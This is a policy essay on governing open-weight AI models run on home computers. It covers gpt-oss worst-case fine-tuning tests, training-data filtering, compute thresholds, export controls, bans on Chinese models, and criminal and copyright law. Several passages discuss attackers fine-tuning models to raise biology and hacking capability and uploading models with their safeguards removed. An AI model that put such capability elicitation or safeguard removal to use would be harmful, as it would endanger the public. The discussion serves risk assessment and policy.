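The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it was about as good as o3. Retraining hardly improved its hacking, and it could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached the High capability level in biology or hacking, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

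This is strong evidence about the larger model, because few attackers could match OpenAI's skill and budget. OpenAI concentrated on that model because it was more capable, and did not run the same test on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a gaming computer. That choice was reasonable, but it leaves only indirect evidence about the model that more people can run at home.

The study also shows that filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways. Halving the datasets still left a great deal to learn from, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything its filter could find.

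### Why a passed test can expire

A test before release measures what attackers can do with existing tools, but those tools keep improving after the weights are published. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss only a web browser and a simple terminal. They acknowledge that better software for directing agents, specialist hacking programs, larger training sets or help from other models could make it more dangerous. An attacker might also train the model on the biology text OpenAI had removed. Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend retesting after major changes to a model or its tools, but once the weights are published, a bad result would come too late to stop the release.

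Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss added little risk. But if every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous level. The researchers make this point too, and say developers should consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms as well as how it compares with existing models.

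They also warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High capability level. By February 2026, a gaming graphics card could run a model about as capable overall as o3, though perhaps worse at biology. A worst-case test of gpt-oss does not measure how dangerous that newer model could become.

### What developers do for small models

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, many of which include models that run at home:

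| Safeguard | Families whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Safety-related selection of training data | 6 of 10 |
| Worst-case testing after retraining | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |

Some developers may have done more than they wrote down. Some of the six described selecting data for later safety training rather than filtering the main training text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how well such safeguards work against real misuse as a key gap in the evidence.

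Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these safeguards, but the framework Z.ai published with Concordia AI in November 2026 calls worst-case testing necessary and ranks filtering among the most durable defences.

The framework focuses on models near the frontier and sets only light checks for models well below it. This saves small developers a lot of work, but the checks could miss a home model that becomes dangerous while still far behind the frontier. To catch such a model, developers need a fixed threshold that applies to models of every size.

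Filtering the training data looks like the best safeguard to build into home models now. Researchers have tested it on models of that size, it is inexpensive, and most people who want a chatbot or a programming assistant would not miss advanced virology. Distillation complicates this, because a small model trained on a larger model's answers can pick up the information that filtering was meant to remove. The small model's developer would therefore have to filter those answers as well as the original training text.

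Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's server. This would preserve some control, but the two parts would have to communicate for every token, so the model would be slower and would not work offline. Filtering the training data avoids these problems, but it has to happen before training, so it cannot protect the public from models already downloaded.

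## Which laws can reach a model on a private machine

A law works only if it applies to somebody the authorities can find. For a model on a private machine, that could be the developer, the site that hosted the file, an exporter, a business that uses the model, or the person at the keyboard. Rules for developers and hosts bind few companies and are fairly easy to enforce, but they restrict everyone's choice of models to stop a small number of people. Criminal law applies to the user directly, but usually after the harm and only if the police hear of it.

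### Developers, and laws that count operations

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which developers to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires the largest of them to publish safety plans.

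Home models fall below both lines. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, which fits on a gaming card at 4 bits, on 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to:

6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 70% of the EU's threshold and 7% of California's. Alibaba would have had to train a model of this size on 52 trillion tokens to cross the EU's threshold.

Much larger mixture-of-experts models can fall below the thresholds too. The original GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. That training also took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, though later rounds of training may have put its successors over the EU's threshold.

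A fixed threshold also exempts more capable models each year. If better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective annually, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, then three years after a model is trained with 10²⁵ operations, a developer could match it with less than 5 × 10²³. Lowering the threshold to compensate would cover many developers whose models are harmless.

Under EU law, the European Commission can still declare that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. This approach works better for home models than counting training operations does, but someone must first test the model and notice the danger.

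These rules almost certainly don't cover people who retrain models at home. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computation that trained the original. A gaming card doing 100 trillion operations per second would take about 730 years to reach that threshold for Qwen3-32B.

A more direct approach is to let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have this power and AI companies to have a duty of care. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including California's. A power to block releases is close to what Amodei's argument for testing implies, and it could apply to a small model as easily as a large one. But an American order could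 not stop Alibaba from publishing a model in China.

### What the EU asks of open models and their users

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025, including Qwen3-32B, have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers normally have to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, only the last two duties apply. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, whose developers must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

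The Act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, whether they run Qwen at home to write a novel or to write threatening letters. Sending such letters is still a crime under other laws.

A doctor who uses the same laptop to help treat patients is a professional user. If the Act classes that use as high-risk, the doctor's employer will have to arrange human oversight and keep records. But in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most duties for high-risk AI until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

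*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current frameworks are not equipped for the risks of open-weight models. This is a fair criticism of the Act as it applies to home computers, because the Act regulates the publication of a small model only lightly and does not regulate its private use.

### Hosting sites

Most people download models from a few sites, so a rule for hosts can affect millions of users without anyone inspecting their computers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content, and a host that ignores a valid report can become liable for that content.

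Checking every model in advance would be much harder. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models, and testing each for just ten minutes would take one machine 57 years. A host could realistically screen the most popular files, verify their uploaders' identities and respond to complaints about the rest.

When one site removes a model, users often upload it to another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai stopped hosting models of real people. Within weeks, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Such a ban still makes models harder for casual users to find.

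When a model is too large for a home computer, governments can also regulate the companies that rent out servers to run it or sell access to it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Someone running a model on a laptop doesn't need such a firm.

### What export controls can do

The order that shut down Fable 5 in June showed how quickly export law can work on a closed model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two legal grounds the government gave. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets officials tell an individual company it needs a licence for specific exports.

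Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only if they are applied at the right points. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the government's retreat over Fable 5 as a sign that even controls on closed models are hard to sustain when people can get comparable models elsewhere.

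In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule controlled the export of weights for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. An American company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them worldwide. Gomes calls this the "open-weight paradox". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

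Export controls are even less suited to the Chinese models that many people run at home, since an American who downloads Qwen is importing it. The president has broad emergency powers over foreign trade, but the main law that grants them exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. Judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. It is unclear whether the exemption covers model weights.

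The US government has more influence over the chips that developers need for training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, among other countries. The rule closes a loophole that let Chinese developers rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. If it works, Alibaba may take longer to train its next model for home computers, but the rule will not affect copies of the current model that people already have.

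Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. A decision by Beijing to restrict them would reduce the supply of large models more than any US export rule has so far, though Beijing could still allow the release of small ones.

### What a ban on open weights would look like

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on which act the law forbids.

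A ban on publishing weights is the easiest to enforce, because few domestic developers can train a capable model, but people could still download foreign models. A ban on hosting would remove those models from American sites, but not from foreign sites or file-sharing networks. A ban on business use would work on companies that keep records and fear fines. Only a ban on possession would apply to a person running a model at home, and enforcing it would mean searching private computers for files that fit on a cheap memory card.

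Even the easiest version could face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In the 1990s and early 2000s, American courts treated the source code of encryption programs as protected speech because programmers use code to communicate ideas. The argument for protecting model weights is weaker because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. These protections would probably include short deadlines for officials and a quick appeal to a judge.

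Critics also doubt that a ban would achieve its purpose. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes a ban on Chinese models on the grounds that it would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares such a ban to US tariffs that raised the price of electric cars.

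These are good arguments against a general ban, but they don't show that every model should be unregulated. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should reduce foreseeable risks. For home models, a duty to filter the training data or test a retrained copy before release seems more useful than a ban, because harmless models would remain available.

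### Businesses that build on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that American companies already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

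The committees examined three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what they found:

- Airbnb used customised Qwen models in customer support, including an assistant that handled about 80,000 interactions a day.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
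- DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in projects that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing one could take up to six months.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so officials had no invoices or contracts to trace. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models". According to the committees, Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site. That figure does not measure how many people kept using the models, or on what kind of computer.

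*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure.

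A bill of materials would help a hospital find out which model its software uses, but it depends on suppliers telling the truth, which is difficult to check. An investigator with access to both sets of weights can often tell that one model is a retrained copy of another. But a distilled model may share no weights with its teacher, so the evidence would have to come from its answers or the developer's records.

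The committees also point to several break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are a more concrete harm than dependence on a foreign supplier, but rules about which models companies use would not have stopped the attacker.

Two days before the report came out, Reuters revealed that the Trump administration was considering requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). Officials hoped the rule would discourage companies from using the models without a ban. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

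Congress has several related proposals. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (The Star, 2026) describes one from September, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reviews two from the autumn.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI bill | Federal government | Promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Advancing in Congress, early September |
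| Senate AI draft | AI developers | Create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | Under negotiation, mid-September |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Remove Chinese models, and software built on them, from federal use | Introduced on 1 October |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Defense Department | Ban listed companies' models and models derived from them | Not law in mid-October |
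| Disclosure plan | Companies using Chinese models | Require a notice on their websites | Under discussion, mid-November |

None of these proposals would forbid a private person from running Qwen on a laptop, but the two procurement bans could influence what companies build. Thomson Reuters, for example, built its own model on Qwen, and the FIREWALL Act might prevent it from selling federal agencies products that use that model. The Senate defence bill goes further by defining "derivative models" to include distilled and quantised ones.

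Developers of closed models are also trying to stop the copying themselves. Zhou reports that in October, Anthropic introduced measures that it said cut the reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90 to 99%. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts. If other companies do the same, distillation will become more expensive, which could slow the improvement of home models more than any of the bills in the table.

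### Crimes committed at home

Most harmful uses of local AI are already crimes. Fraud, blackmail and breaking into computers are illegal whichever model the criminal uses, so these laws need little change. Lawmakers have gone further mainly for sexual images, by making it a crime to possess certain AI models.

British law already treated realistic fake images of child abuse like photographs, so making or possessing them was illegal. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. A person can therefore commit a crime by keeping such a model on a disk, even if the police cannot prove that it produced any particular image.

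The offence covers tools that someone made or adapted for this purpose. It leaves general image generators legal, although some can produce the same material, because banning them would affect millions of ordinary users. Prosecutors therefore have to show what a model is for. That is easy if the model came from a forum for abusers or its owner trained it on illegal pictures, but harder if it is an uncensored general model.

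Testing a model can produce illegal images, so the Act lets the government authorise developers and child-protection groups to do such tests. Creating a sexual image of an adult without their consent has been a crime in England and Wales since early 2026, even if the maker never shares it.

In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to ban AI systems that make either kind of image, giving companies until December to comply. Because the ban is part of the AI Act, it does not cover people who use such systems privately, who are instead subject to national criminal law.

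The United States protects private possession more strongly. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed the possession charge against a man accused of making obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that people may possess obscene material in their own homes, a protection that does not cover images of real children. The charges of producing and distributing the images remained, and the government appealed the dismissal. The ruling shows that a British-style ban on tools could be difficult to adopt in the United States.

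### Copyright without a company to sue

Copyright owners prefer to sue companies. The music industry shut down the file-sharing service Napster with one lawsuit. It later sued thousands of individual people who shared files, at great cost, but did not end file sharing. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued the image service Midjourney, rather than its users, for producing pictures of their characters.

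If someone makes the same picture with a downloaded model, no company ran the model, and the studio will probably never know about the picture. If the user posts it, the studio can ask the website to remove it, as with any other copy. The studio probably loses little from pictures that stay on private disks, though it would lose more if people could make convincing films at home instead of buying them.

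Suing the developer is still possible but often does little good. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and it could afford to because it sells its models. A small group that gives its models away lacks that income, and a foreign developer may be beyond the court's reach. Getty Images sued the developer of Stable Diffusion in London but had to drop its main claim, about training, because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

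Courts also disagree about whether weights contain copies of the training material. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures. A week later, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce. Both were first-instance rulings, which higher courts could overturn. If other courts apply the Munich reasoning to a downloadable model, every download might make a new copy of the copyrighted material, and copyright owners could demand that Hugging Face remove the file.

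### How the police would find out

When a crime takes place entirely on one offline computer, no company reports it. Police usually find such offenders through their contact with other people. Hugh Nelson, whom an English court jailed for 18 years in 2024, used a 3D design program with AI features to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. Police caught him after he offered to make images for an undercover officer in a chat room.

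Investigators who obtain a computer may find a lot of evidence on it. Chat programs often keep a history, and some image generators write the prompt, model name and random starting number into each picture. An expert can enter the same details and check whether the model produces the same picture. But a careful user can delete all this or encrypt the disk. British police can order a suspect to reveal the password, and refusal can bring up to five years in prison in child-abuse cases, but an order can't recover a password the suspect has forgotten.

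Finding offenders who contact nobody would require searching computers without a specific suspicion. In 2021, Apple planned a limited version of this, in which iPhones would compare photos with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Security experts objected that governments could add political images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. The system would not have found newly generated images, because they match nothing on the list.

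A scanner for illegal models would have to recognise altered copies, so it would make mistakes. Suppose one computer in 10,000 contains an illegal model, and a scanner detects 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among 10 million computers, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 that contain an illegal model and about 10,000 that don't. If police investigated the owner of every flagged computer, more than nine in ten of those people would have done nothing wrong, and each investigation could expose their medical records, private messages and political plans.

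RAND found that many ordinary tasks use more computing than the harmful ones, so monitoring how much computing people do would not solve this. Chip licences have the same problem. A targeted search based on a tip and authorised by a warrant intrudes on far fewer people. It will miss offenders who never share anything, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for keeping everyone else's devices private. When the images show real people, the tradeoff is worst for victims who never find out.

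### Community oversight and safe harbours

Sokhansanj proposes that governments share the work of governing local AI with other bodies. Part of the plan is "polycentric" governance, in which many bodies make rules for the areas they know best. A medical association could set standards for local models in clinics, a hosting site could decide what it accepts, and volunteers could examine popular models for hidden flaws. Sokhansanj also wants the communities that AI affects to take part in decisions.

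The idea of polycentric governance draws heavily on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how villagers manage shared fisheries, forests and water without a central authority. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource, members who watched one another, and penalties that increased with repeated offences. Local AI has these features only where people share models. Users of Hugging Face can examine a published model, report it and shun its maker, but they cannot see what a stranger does with a copy at home or stop that person from using it.

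Community oversight is therefore likely to help people who want to behave responsibly, such as a doctor choosing a safe model. It could also catch dangerous files soon after someone uploads them. It offers little protection against a determined criminal, who doesn't need to belong to the community.

Sokhansanj's other main proposal is a liability safe harbour, a rule that protects people from lawsuits or prosecution if they take specified precautions. US copyright law has had one since 1998 for websites that promptly remove pirated material after a complaint. A developer of local AI might qualify by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, testing a retrained copy of the model and publishing the results. If someone else later misused the model, victims could not sue the developer for releasing it.

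This would most help small developers, who cannot afford a long lawsuit. Britain's permission to test image models similarly protects people who might otherwise break the law while trying to prevent crime.

However, a safe harbour encourages precautions only if developers would otherwise fear liability. American developers' responsibility for what strangers do with their models is unclear, so many may see little to gain from it. The Senate's proposed duty of care would change that, so the two measures would work better together. The list of precautions would also need regular updating. For example, a law that accepted trained refusals as sufficient would shield developers from liability without making anyone else safer. Neither measure would do much to influence a foreign developer with no business in the United States, or someone who anonymously uploads a model with its safeguards removed.
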